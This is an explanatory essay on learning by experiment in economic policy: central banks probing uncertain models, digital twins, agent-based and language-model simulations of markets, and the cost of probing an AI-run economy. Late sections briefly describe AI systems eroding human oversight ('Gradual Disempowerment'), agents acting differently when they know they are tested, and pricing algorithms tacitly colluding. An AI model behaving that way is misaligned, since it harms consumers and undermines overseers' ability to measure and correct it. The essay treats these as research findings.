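Leaving out the noise, this gives a loss of 2.25 per period, or 9 in total if each period counts 75 percent as much as the one before. Trying x = 4 gives an average loss of 4.5 in the first period, but the outcome then centres on either 0 or 3, which usually shows which slope is correct, and the expected total loss is below 6. The trap exists only if the two slopes have opposite signs, so the policymaker must be unsure even of the direction of the effect.

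When both constants can take any value, there are many such traps. In one of Wieland's simulations, a passive learner kept x near 1.4 for almost 40 periods when the right value was 4. A few informative moves then corrected the estimates, and policy shifted abruptly. An outside observer would probably have concluded that the economy had changed. Wieland (1999) finds in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* that the same separation of learning from control can persistently bias policy under the kind of uncertainty that followed German reunification.

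In a more realistic model, the best policy is usually cautious. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, advised central banks to calculate the right change in policy "and then do less". Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, tested this advice for a bank that cares only about inflation and lowers it by raising unemployment. He found that the best rule generally lies between the cautious rule and certainty equivalence. The table uses two published sets of estimates for the United States and gives the differences in percentage points of unemployment.

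| Source of the estimates | Inflation above target | Best rule below certainty equivalence by | Best rule above the cautious rule by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrer (1995) | 2 points | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Fuhrer (1995) | 3 points | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Staiger, Stock and Watson (2002) | 2 points | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Staiger, Stock and Watson (2002) | 3 points | 0.67 | 0.33 |

These gaps are small compared with the size of the policy response. Both sources estimate that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.28 points, so certainty equivalence would raise unemployment by about 7 points to remove 2 points of inflation at once. No real central bank would do that, and a bank that also cared about unemployment would respond less under every rule.

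The information motive dominates when inflation is close to its target, typically within one percentage point. Ordinary policy then calls for almost no movement, so the bank learns almost nothing from it, while a small extra move does little harm. If the standard error is also larger than the estimate, the best rule departs from the neutral setting even when inflation is exactly on target. The motive weakens when firms and investors form expectations rationally, because their expectations help the bank stabilize inflation.

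If the economy drifts, the losses from probing become permanent, as they did for other drifting plants. Wieland (1999), in *Learning and Control*, reported preliminary results from a project that led to a 2002 article with Günter Beck. In these results, the policymaker repeatedly gives up some current performance to experiment and tolerates lasting fluctuations as a result. Beck and Wieland (2001) extended the problem to an economy in which private expectations also affect the trade-off. Amman and Kendrick (2014), in *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks*, recomputed the best rule from the 2002 article with a different method and got the same general shape. This supports the numerical method more than the result about drift, because they set the drift to zero.

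### A policymaker with two theories

Suppose the policymaker has two complete theories and doesn't know which is true. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, fitted two theories to US data from 1948 to 1963, and both fitted about equally well. The first, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, has a trade-off that policy can exploit:

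U(t) = 0.23 + 0.80·U(t−1) − 0.28·π(t) + noise

In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation matters:

U(t) = 0.07 + 0.85·U(t−1) − 0.25·[π(t) − πᵉ(t)] + noise

Here U is the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, π is quarterly inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that the policymaker planned and everyone expected, all in percentage points. Under the first theory, one extra point of inflation per quarter eventually lowers unemployment by about 1.4 points. Under the second, planned inflation does not lower unemployment, so the best plan is zero inflation.

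Cogley and colleagues compare two policymakers who both use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory. One considers how its current policy will affect its later beliefs. The other plans every quarter as if its beliefs would never change, and so learns only passively.

The experimenting policymaker plans more inflation when unemployment is high and less when it is low, since high unemployment is the cheapest time to find out whether stimulus works. The two plans never differ by more than 0.8 points of quarterly inflation, and they differ most when the policymaker is undecided. Experimenting lowers the expected loss by less than half a percent. It also shortens the median time to identify the true theory (with 99 percent confidence) by only about a tenth:

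| True theory | Initial probability of the trade-off theory | Quarters needed with experiments | Quarters needed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| No trade-off | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Trade-off | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| No trade-off | 99% | 97 | 107 |

Passive learning does so well because a policymaker who believes in the trade-off varies inflation anyway, in response to unemployment. A policymaker who believes Lucas keeps planned inflation near zero. With planned inflation that low and unemployment at its natural rate, the two theories' forecasts for the next quarter differ by only 0.16 points, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.55. Planning inflation of 2 percent a quarter would widen the difference to 0.39 points. A mistaken follower of Lucas therefore needs more than 60 years to discover the error, while a mistaken believer in the trade-off needs about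 25.

When Lucas's theory was true, average inflation over the first ten years was 21 to 38 percent higher without experiments. The gain from experimenting was still small, partly because the loss function gave inflation only a tenth of the weight of unemployment. With equal weights, the gain was considerably larger. With a weight of 16 on inflation, it was very small again, because the policymaker then planned hardly any inflation with or without experiments.

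A more serious limitation is that Cogley and colleagues assume one of the two theories is true and the policymaker knows every coefficient of both. They acknowledge that they have substantially understated how hard the problem is if policymakers' real doubts are broader.

In 2008 Lars Hansen joined the three to study a policymaker who distrusts the theories and the probabilities attached to them. To guard against wrong probabilities, the policymaker gives extra weight to the theory with the worse expected loss. If that loss exceeds the other theory's by θ, the odds on the worse theory rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so even odds become 73 to 27. A low θ means little trust in the original odds. A separate adjustment guards against errors within each theory by treating harmful shocks as more likely than the theory implies. These two adjustments change the policy in different ways, so wanting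 to be safe doesn't by itself determine how much to experiment.

### When the public learns too

Passive learning can also be worse than not learning at all, although learning helped in the first example in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty* (Svensson and Williams, 2007). In that economy, nobody looks ahead and the policy's effect switches occasionally between −0.5 and −1.5. Experimenting added only a little to the gains from learning. Its benefit became noticeable only when the two possible effects were far apart and both the economy's deviations and the effects themselves were very persistent.

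Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, then let current inflation depend partly on the inflation people expect next period. They compared a policymaker who never updates beliefs from the data, one who learns passively, and one who experiments optimally. The public always shares the policymaker's information and beliefs.

In one case, where nobody knows how strongly inflation responds to output, passive learning raised the expected loss by roughly 0.3 to 0.7, from a level between 20 and 28. Optimal experimentation recovered only about 0.02 of this increase. In the other case, where nobody knows how forward-looking inflation is, learning again raised the expected loss, and experimenting made almost no difference. Uncertainty also made policy more aggressive here, so Brainard's argument for caution does not apply to every unknown parameter.

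Learning can do harm because new data change beliefs, and the average expected loss after the change can be higher than the loss before it. Suppose the expected loss is 20 when the probability of one regime is 50 percent, 18 when it is 20 percent and 23 when it is 80 percent. If the probability is now 50 percent and the next observation is equally likely to move it to 20 or 80 percent, the expected loss rises from 20 to 20.5. In an economy where people look ahead, these shifts in belief also change their expectations, which can make inflation harder to stabilise. Svensson and Williams suspect that the harm from learning depends partly on their assumption that the public learns exactly what the policymaker learns.

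The best experiment can therefore be a policy that reacts less. When policymakers did not know how inflation responds to output, the optimal policymaker reacted less than the passive one in order to slow learning.

### Wrong models that confirm themselves

In all these calculations, the true model is among those the policymaker considers. If it isn't, policy can settle into a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which a wrong model correctly predicts everything that happens under the policy chosen using it. Thomas Sargent used this idea in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) to explain how a government could keep inflation high for no benefit.

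Suppose unemployment averages 5 percent at any expected rate of inflation, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The government plans inflation of 5 percent, the public expects it, and small random surprises move both variables. A regression on these data gives

unemployment = 10 − inflation

The government takes this for a trade-off it can exploit. If it wants to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation, the regression implies that its best choice is 5 percent inflation, which it already has. The regression also predicts 10 percent unemployment at zero inflation. Unemployment would actually stay at 5 percent, but the government never collects the data that would show this.

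This closely resembles the incomplete learning described earlier. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) proves that, in a related problem, certainty-equivalent estimates have a positive probability of settling on an uninformative value that can be wrong.

In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent showed in 2002 how a government that discounts old data can move away from high inflation. Sometimes a run of chance shocks makes the estimated trade-off weaker. Suppose the slope falls from −1 to −0.5 while the line still passes through the observed averages. The government now plans inflation of 3 percent and expects unemployment to rise by one point. The public expects the lower inflation too, so unemployment doesn't rise. The new data make the estimated trade-off weaker still, the government cuts inflation again, and inflation soon falls close to zero.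 Economists call such a departure an *escape*.

The low inflation doesn't last. Once planned inflation is steady, surprises again cause most of the variation in inflation, and the regression's slope gradually returns to −1. Inflation slowly rises back towards 5 percent until the next escape.

Escapes have much in common with bursting in adaptive control, including the long quiet period and the sudden supply of informative data. But a burst can wreck the plant, while an escape takes the economy to a better outcome. Bursting also often happens after the estimates have drifted freely, whereas in Sargent's economy the data keep pulling the estimates back towards the self-confirming values, and only an unusual series of shocks can trigger an escape. Slower forgetting makes escapes much rarer. The slow return to high inflation is closer to Åström's bursting example with the omitted constant.

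A government could also escape deliberately by planning lower inflation for a while and watching unemployment. This possibility is a stronger argument for experiments than the half-percent gain that Cogley and colleagues calculated, because their policymaker already had the right theory.

### The objections

Blinder rejected experiments on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Lucas thought that grand social experiments were "best admired at a distance", and that economists should gain confidence in the parts of a programme before running it at their neighbours' expense. Cogley and colleagues, who quote both, compare passive learning with the best possible experiment. They add that this experiment is very hard to design, and that many inferior ones would do worse than no experiment.

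People who lose their jobs in a policy experiment have not agreed to take part, and they can't withdraw. In Wieland's calculations for inflation 2 points above target, the best rule raises unemployment by 0.35 to 0.62 points more than the cautious rule. In a labour force of 170 million, roughly that of the United States, this is between 600,000 and just over a million people. The best rule would also bring lower inflation sooner and better policy later, but the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who benefit.

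Experiments can also damage a central bank's credibility. A bank that raises inflation to test a theory looks much like one that has given up its target. People may respond differently to an announced test than to a lasting change, but concealing the test gives them reason to distrust the bank's next announcement. Martin Ellison and Natacha Valla (2001) found that activist policy designed to speed up learning makes inflation expectations more volatile, which gives the bank another reason for caution.

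Policy also affects other countries through exchange rates. Ellison, Lucio Sarno and Jouko Vilmunen (2007) found that activism is optimal when central banks coordinate their policies, but that caution is better without coordination, partly because it protects each bank from manipulation by the others.

Svensson and Williams suggest that if the gains from experimenting are as small as in their examples, there is little need to face the ethical problems. That conclusion is reasonable for routine interest-rate decisions, though they call their results preliminary. It is less convincing where the policymaker may be stuck with a wrong model, because avoiding experiments then also harms people. In Sargent's example, the public lives with 5 percent inflation year after year without any benefit.

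### Randomising what has to wait anyway

Many policies can't reach everyone at once, so a government can learn a lot about their effects by choosing at random who gets them first. Mexico did this with Progresa, a programme that began in 1997 and paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family kept up with health checks. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, officials randomly chose 320 to start in 1998, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later.

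Paul Schultz (2004) found that the programme raised school enrolment by about 3.4 percentage points on average, and by nearly 15 points among girls who had just finished primary school. The programme continued and expanded after a change of government in 2000.

This design answers part of the consent objection. Families could decline the money, and the government lacked the means to start everywhere at once, so some families would have had to wait anyway. But the families in the later villages didn't choose to wait, and the justification fails if officials prolong the wait to keep a comparison group.

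Staggered starts also can't measure effects that reach every village. If a programme changes wages, prices or taxes nationwide, villages that have started it and villages still waiting both experience the change, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Monetary policy works almost entirely through such effects. A central bank sets one interest rate for its whole currency area, so it has no second economy to compare with and can randomise only the timing or size of its rate changes.

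## Simulations and digital twins in place of live experiments

A central bank has no second economy to experiment on, but it can simulate one. It can then run the same recession a thousand times under different policies without anyone losing a job. How much the bank learns about the real economy depends on where the simulation's equations and numbers came from.

### From simulation to digital twin

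A *simulation* is a program that computes step by step how a system would behave. With invented values of a and b, the plant equation simulates an imaginary heated room. Fitting the two constants to records of a real room gives a *calibrated model* of that room as it was when the records were made. A *digital twin* is updated as the room changes. The National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), define it as a virtual representation that mimics a system, takes in new data from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions about it. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, and much of the early work concerned the condition of airframes and aircraft engines.

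A twin needs a steady supply of measurements from sensors, inspections or operating logs. It also needs repeated *validation*, which means checking how accurately it represents the real system for its intended use. A twin that predicts when an engine needs maintenance may not help design the engine's controller. Validation can also become outdated when the engine, its sensors or the twin changes.

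Information also flows from the twin to the system. A twin that estimates its constants from the plant's data and then sets the plant's inputs is an indirect adaptive controller, however much physics it contains, and it can suffer the same parameter drift and bursting. The National Academies warn that the interaction between a twin and its system may create new instabilities.

### Three twins of one room

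The argument for experimenting on a simulator instead of the plant is that if the simulator responds to every input as the plant does, the experiment gives the same answer without the risk. Records of normal operation show whether the two match, the argument goes, so with enough data and computing power, nobody will need to probe a live system.

The weak step is the one about records. Suppose three engineers build twins of the heated room from data recorded at a gain of 1, assuming that b is 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. As shown earlier, these data determine only a − b, so with a suitable a for each, all three twins predict the next temperature equally well, however often they are updated. But their predictions for a gain of 2.5 differ. In the first twin, deviations shrink by 60 percent per step, as they do now. In the second, they shrink by 65 percent and change sign, and in the third they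 grow by 10 percent. Each prediction depends on the assumed b, and running a twin more times makes its prediction more precise without adding information about the room.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same probabilities as the real outcomes would have if someone imposed those actions. Without added assumptions, even unlimited records can't establish what a sequence of actions would do if the people in the records sometimes acted differently. For example, a doctor may have chosen a drug because of how ill the patient looked, which nobody wrote down.

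Records can still show that a twin is wrong. Suppose blood pressure always lies between 40 and 140, and the 60 percent of patients who received a drug averaged 70. If everyone had received it, the other 40 percent could have averaged anything from 40 to 140, so the overall average would lie between 58 and 98. The data rule out a twin that predicts an average of 105, but they are consistent with both a twin that predicts 60 and one that predicts 95. If doctors had assigned the drug by coin flip, the treated patients' average would equal the average with everyone treated, apart from sampling error.

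The bounds get wider for longer treatments. If doctors choose a given action 60 percent of the time in each of five hours, and the choices are independent, only 8 percent of records follow the whole sequence and the bounds cover 92 percent of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by considering patients whose condition developed similarly, because doctors treat such patients more alike. They applied the method to sepsis in the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records. Earlier checks of the simulator had compared its outputs with published values and expert opinion.

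Engineers have an advantage here because they can often measure everything that influences both the input and the output, but this isn't sufficient. For example, the controller u(t) = −y(t) uses only the recorded temperature, yet its records contain just one input for each temperature.

A digital twin can contain knowledge gained elsewhere. If someone has tested the heater in a laboratory and measured the room's heat capacity, b is known, and a record at one gain is enough to find a. The twin then replaces a live experiment on this room because somebody has already experimented on its parts. Economists have much less such knowledge about households and firms.

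The western North American power grid is a useful benchmark because its engineers have published both predictions and test results. Its simulations are calibrated models that engineers correct occasionally, not digital twins in the strict sense. Although these simulations rest on well-understood physics, they at first failed to reproduce the grid's 1996 breakup. The predictions for the damping controller were much better, but engineers had calculated them from probing tests on the live grid.

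### Economies simulated one household at a time

Agent-based macroeconomic models simulate individual households, firms and banks and add up the results. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces data-driven versions to a 1974 model by Bergmann, which fitted US statistics from 1967 to 1970. Most later models only reproduced typical patterns such as booms, busts and a few very large firms. Reproducing such patterns is a weak test, because a model with enough free parameters can produce almost any pattern.

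Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, set a harder test by forecasting data they had not used to set up the model. Their model represents the Austrian economy at full scale, with millions of agents and 64 industries. Firms combine labour, capital and other firms' products in fixed proportions taken from national statistics. Buyers search for sellers at random but are more likely to find large or cheap ones. All agents forecast growth and inflation with an AR(1) rule, which predicts a variable from its own last value, and firms use these forecasts to set prices and output. Most parameters come directly from statistics or accounting identities, which leaves little freedom to tune the model.

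The model was started in 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, and 500 runs from each were averaged. The benchmarks included a DSGE model, the standard type at central banks, and a simple AR(1) equation for GDP growth.

| Forecast horizon | Typical AR(1) error for GDP | Agent-based model's error | DSGE model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52% | 1.7% smaller | 1.1% smaller |
| 4 quarters | 1.26% | 5.5% larger | 8.2% larger |
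| 12 quarters | 2.89% | 2.7% larger | 3.7% smaller |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so the agent-based model, with millions of simulated agents, forecast GDP about as well as the AR(1) benchmark, a single equation with two coefficients. This may be partly because the agents use the same kind of equation. The DSGE model did no better, and the agent-based model can also forecast individual industries, though its accuracy varies. Compared with a vector autoregression, its forecasts were 8 to 24 percent more accurate for construction, but its three-year error for real estate was nearly four times as large.

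Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data, and the Austrian tables that show what each industry buys from the others appear four to five years late.

Later models have forecast better or reached policymakers. The model in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) added housing and more varied households, covered 38 countries, and beat both the Austrian model's design and AR(1) by a highly significant margin. *CANVAS* (2022) introduced an agent-based model at the Bank of Canada because the bank's two existing models could not easily include detailed differences between households and firms. In the journal version, Hommes, He and colleagues (2024) report that the model forecasts competitively with standard models and that the bank uses it to support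 projections and alternative scenarios. The Bank of Italy has an open-source version of Poledna's model, *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026).

### Good forecasts, opposite policy advice

A model's forecasting accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict what would happen under a different policy. The Austrian agent-based and DSGE models forecast GDP about equally well, but they make opposite assumptions about how people respond to announcements. In the DSGE model, people understand the economy and react at once to a credible promise of lower inflation. In the agent-based model, they extrapolate from past data, so a promise changes nothing until inflation has moved.

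Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A central bank announces that it will cut inflation from 5 to 2 percent, and does so. If people believe the announcement, unemployment doesn't change. If they go on expecting 5 percent, it initially rises by 1.5 points. A simulation of the policy will produce one result or the other depending on which expectations the modelers assumed.

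Poledna and colleagues came closer to a policy test when they gave the models the actual later values of exports, imports and government spending. The benchmark's three-year error for GDP fell by half, to 1.44 percent. The agent-based model's error was 12 percent lower than that, but the difference was again not significant. Nobody had varied government spending independently of the economy, so this doesn't show that the model would correctly predict the effect of extra spending. Poledna and colleagues describe predicting the effects of policy as a potential application.

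A real test would put a past policy surprise into the simulation and compare the simulated effect with the measured one. For interest rates, many wrong models would currently pass, because published estimates of the effect on output differ so widely.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulated people who follow fixed rules can react to something new only in ways set in advance, but language models might react more flexibly. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a plan for *economic world models*. In each step, agents update their beliefs and choose actions, markets turn those actions into prices and quantities, and the rules of the market can change. The plan's six levels run from agents with fixed rules, through language-model agents, to "economic twins" that stay aligned with real observations.

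Their literature survey found that most work was at the lower levels and that few systems had lasting empirical alignment and validated mechanisms. They add that reaching a higher level does not guarantee consistent answers about untried policies. They also want to train agents inside the simulated economy and then use those agents to improve the simulation. Their design's comparison with real observations is essential here, because without outside data the agents and the simulation could become consistent with each other without matching any real economy.

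The evidence on whether language models behave like people is mixed. Han and colleagues cite 2025 research by Bini and others, in which models made biased choices in tasks about preferences but gave more rational answers in some tasks about beliefs. Changing the prompt reduced some of the biases, so a modeller must also assume that the chosen prompt represents the public. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) reproduced several classic experiments with simulated participants, but some models answered general-knowledge questions far more accurately than people do. An economy of such agents could lack the mistakes and disagreements that drive real markets.

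The most favourable evidence comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The study directly tested predictions about interventions, which most tests of forecasting models do not. However, answering a survey once is much simpler than setting prices or looking for work over several years while everyone else adjusts too.

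Even a simulated agent that behaves exactly like a person can react only to what the simulated world contains. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns an economist's hunch into an experiment on a simulated economy. The system accepts only hypotheses that the simulator's variables and interventions can express. Otherwise, it must report what is missing and suggest a substitute, which is a sensible safeguard for any simulation.

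### Markets that run the actual agents

If the real market will consist of language models, it matters less whether they resemble people, because researchers can put the actual agents into the simulation, which they can't do with a population of households.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. For example, a customer who wanted a particular dish and outdoor seating got no value from a purchase that lacked either. When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers.

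The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 search results to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, although in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. A business in such a market would gain more from a faster reply than from a better product. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that such a bias can affect a whole market.

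In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents based on five language models hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The buyer had to pay half the agreed price, then inspected the work and decided whether to pay the rest. After computing costs, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per task as agents that did all their own tasks, and wealth was more equal. But buyers underpaid for 14 percent of adequate work.

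Changing the rules had effects a designer might not expect. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families collapsed, without the expected gains in quality or wealth. Replacing unsuccessful agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth. The researchers changed the rules deliberately and ran each experiment ten times, so these are measured effects of interventions, though only within the simulated market.

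### What each use has to get right

A simulation can rule out dangerous policies without being accurate in every respect. Suppose the operator of the heated room knows only that a − b = 0.4 and that b lies between 0.2 and 2. Simulating the whole range shows that a gain of 5 would be unstable for every b above 0.35, so the operator should not try it. A gain of 1.5 is stable throughout the range. The range of models must include the real plant, and for an economy it should include models in which crises can happen. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that the usual way of solving DSGE models suppresses the feedback loops behind crises, while agent-based simulation preserves them. To validate a model for this use, economists would check whether it signals past crises from earlier data and how often it gives false alarms.

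Simulations can also help choose a live experiment. Twins of the room with b = 0.5 and b = 1 make identical predictions at the present gain, but with a test input of one unit their predictions differ by half a degree, which is as large as the noise. Averaging over 16 repetitions reduces the noise to a quarter of that difference. An announced policy change would distinguish the two Austrian models better than more quarters of ordinary data would. If all the candidate models are wrong, the experiment may be uninformative, which is acceptable as long as someone has separately checked that it is safe.

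Tests of actual AI agents need the same model versions, instructions, tools and memory that the agents will have in service. They also need realistic customers and competitors, and agents that behave the same even when they can tell that the market is simulated. The markets in *Magentic Marketplace* were static and no agent learned from earlier rounds, but real businesses would soon learn to exploit an agent's preference for the first offer. A simulated market should therefore run long enough for businesses to adapt, and its results should match real market data that was not used to build the simulation. Liu and colleagues describe field evaluation with platform operators and the people the agents represent as an important next step.

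## What probing an AI-run economy would cost and risk

Researchers can check a simulated market against a real one only if someone has measured how the real one responds, which eventually requires changing something in a live economy. The cost of that experiment depends partly on who makes the decisions in that economy.

In an *AI-run economy*, AI systems would make most decisions on prices, production, credit and trade. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could lead there. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to firms that didn't, and people's share of income and spending would shrink even as GDP grew. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy serves people in large part because it relies on them in these ways.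 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Its *permeability* is the degree to which events inside and outside affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people build something else. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how much of economics would still apply when the buyers and sellers are optimisers whose objectives nobody can be sure of.

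No economy is close to being run by AI yet. Ndidi Oteh, the chief executive of Accenture Song, said that AI agents made less than 1 percent of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 and could reach 10 percent next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower figure, about one Black Friday order in 6,150. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. But simpler algorithms already set prices on digital platforms and trade shares in fractions of a second, and these markets give some idea of what probing an AI-run economy would involve.

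### The argument

The case that probing would be expensive and dangerous has five premises:

1. Overseers need to know how the economy responds to intervention.
2. Records of normal operation don't reveal this.
3. Probing can reveal it, at a cost that rises with the noise, the accuracy required and the speed at which the economy changes.
4. AI agents adapt to probes, so the measured response may not last.
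5. A probe can destabilise the economy.

If all five are true, overseers have to choose between running costly experiments and steering the economy with a poor model of it. But each of the five faces a serious objection.

### Steering with a poor model

Many central banks have kept inflation low for long periods, even though estimates of how much a rate rise lowers output differ widely. Feedback can work with a poor model, as the self-tuning regulator showed, so overseers of an AI-run economy may need to know little more than the sign of an effect and its rough size.

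This is a good objection as long as the economy reacts more slowly than its overseers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. If the agents' reactions to one another make a deviation grow by 1 percent an hour, an overseer who acts once a week will find it more than five times as large as the week before. Automatic guardrails could keep up, but somebody has to set their strength in advance, which requires some knowledge of how the agents respond.

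A regulator may not even know the sign of an intervention's effect. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI agents' mistaken purchases lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. Making those agents more accurate could therefore leave consumers worse off.

### What ordinary records contain

If AI agents quickly offset every shock, the economy's records would be as uninformative as those of Friedman's thermostat. Learning algorithms can also stop trying alternatives. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggest that the algorithms explored too little, and found that forcing them to explore moved prices towards the competitive level. If two such sellers have settled on a price of 8, the records may contain a million sales at 8 and none at 6, and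 so couldn't show what a price cap of 6 would do.

Natural shocks may fill some of these gaps. An outage at one AI company, for example, would let researchers see what happens when its agents stop trading. Without running an experiment, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms, which became widely available there in 2017.

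But the researchers didn't know which stations had adopted algorithms, so they had to infer it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. A regulator could require companies to report when they adopt algorithms. A harder problem is that natural shocks reveal only the effects of the changes that happen to occur. The German data show what happens when stations adopt algorithms, but not how the algorithms would respond to a new tax.

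### A rough estimate of the time needed

A simple calculation shows how the cost of probing depends on its size. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast for any real economy. Suppose overseers raise or lower an interest rate by p points at random each quarter, while other causes make output growth vary with a standard deviation of s points. After N quarters, the estimated effect of a one-point rate change has a typical error of s/(p·√N). If overseers want twice that error to be no larger than a tolerance d, they need

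N = (2s / (d·p))²

With s = 0.7, d = 0.5 and a probe of 0.25 points, N is about 125 quarters, or 31 years. A probe of one point would take only about 8 quarters. The sum of the squared probes is about 7.8 either way, so if harm grows with the square of the probe, the larger probe does no more harm in total and gives the answer 16 times sooner. The larger probe is worse if harm rises abruptly beyond some threshold, as it does when firms go bankrupt.

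The formula rests on several simplifications, most of which make the estimate too low. It assumes that the whole response arrives within the quarter, though output may take two years to respond fully. It also assumes that the noise in one quarter is unrelated to the noise in the next, that the effect is proportional to the probe, and that only one number is unknown.

Collecting data weekly instead of quarterly would help little. Each weekly figure would contain a thirteenth of the quarterly response but more than a quarter of the quarterly noise, and having 13 times as many observations would only make up for this. A faster response would help a lot. If AI agents adjusted fully within a week, and the noise in each weekly figure were still 0.7 points, 125 weeks of data, or about two and a half years, would be enough.

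Complete records of every transaction would remove measurement errors but not genuine shocks. If measurement error accounted for half the variance, removing it would halve the probing time. Complete records may be hard to get, though, because the agents belong to many users and organisations. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single party may be able to see the whole system's state.

The noise could also be larger than it is now. If 10,000 shoppers each misjudge what they need by 10 percent, independently, their average error is about 0.1 percent. If they all use one AI model that makes the same 10 percent mistake for each of them, the average error stays at 10 percent. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that AI mistakes would leave prices undistorted only if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

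### When the agents change first

The estimate also assumes that the economy does not change during the experiment. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) shows how quickly a population of AI agents can change. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, first detected Meta's shopping agent Muse on its network in the week of 21 September 2026. By the last week of November, Muse was placing 53 percent of all agent orders there. Over roughly the same period, the share of agent orders placed through stores' ordinary web pages, rather than a special protocol for agents, rose from 15 to 80 percent. A study of shopping agents completed in early September would have been badly out of date by Black Friday.

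The table uses the same formula to find the probe that overseers would need to finish measuring before the agents change.

| Time for a full response | Time until the agents change | Responses observed | Probe needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 31 years | 125 | 0.25 |
| A quarter | 2 years | 8 | 1.0 |
| A quarter | 6 months | 2 | 2.0 |
| A week | 6 months | 26 | 0.55 |
| A week | 2 weeks | 2 | 2.0 |

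An economy that responds 13 times as fast but also changes 13 times as fast is as hard to measure as before. In both cases, the estimate is ready just as it goes out of date, so a useful experiment would need an even larger probe. If the effect instead drifted gradually, by about 0.05 points a quarter, the tracking limit derived earlier implies a continuous probe of about 0.56 points.

### Many small tests, and why they interfere

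Overseers could avoid large probes by running many small ones. If 100 separate markets each had the same amount of noise, randomising the probe separately in each would cut the time needed from 125 quarters to little more than one. Online platforms already run many randomised tests.

These tests can mislead when the people in them affect one another, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose a ride-sharing platform has 120 cars and 200 potential riders, and offers half of the riders a discount. Of the riders with the discount, 90 percent request a car, compared with 60 percent of the others, which makes 150 requests for 120 cars. If the cars are shared in proportion to requests, 72 discounted riders and 48 others get a ride, so the discount seems to increase rides by half. But giving everyone the discount would add no rides, because all 120 cars would be busy even if everyone paid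 the normal price.

A *switchback experiment* deals with interference by switching the whole market between two settings at random times, so that all riders face the same price at any moment. This creates *carryover*, where one period affects the next because the cars start wherever the previous period left them. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proves that in an optimal design both the first and the last block must last longer than the carryover. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) used records of earlier experiments on a ride-sharing platform to choose the switching times. Its design kept each setting for twice as long on average as the platform's usual design and reduced the mean squared error by 33 percent.

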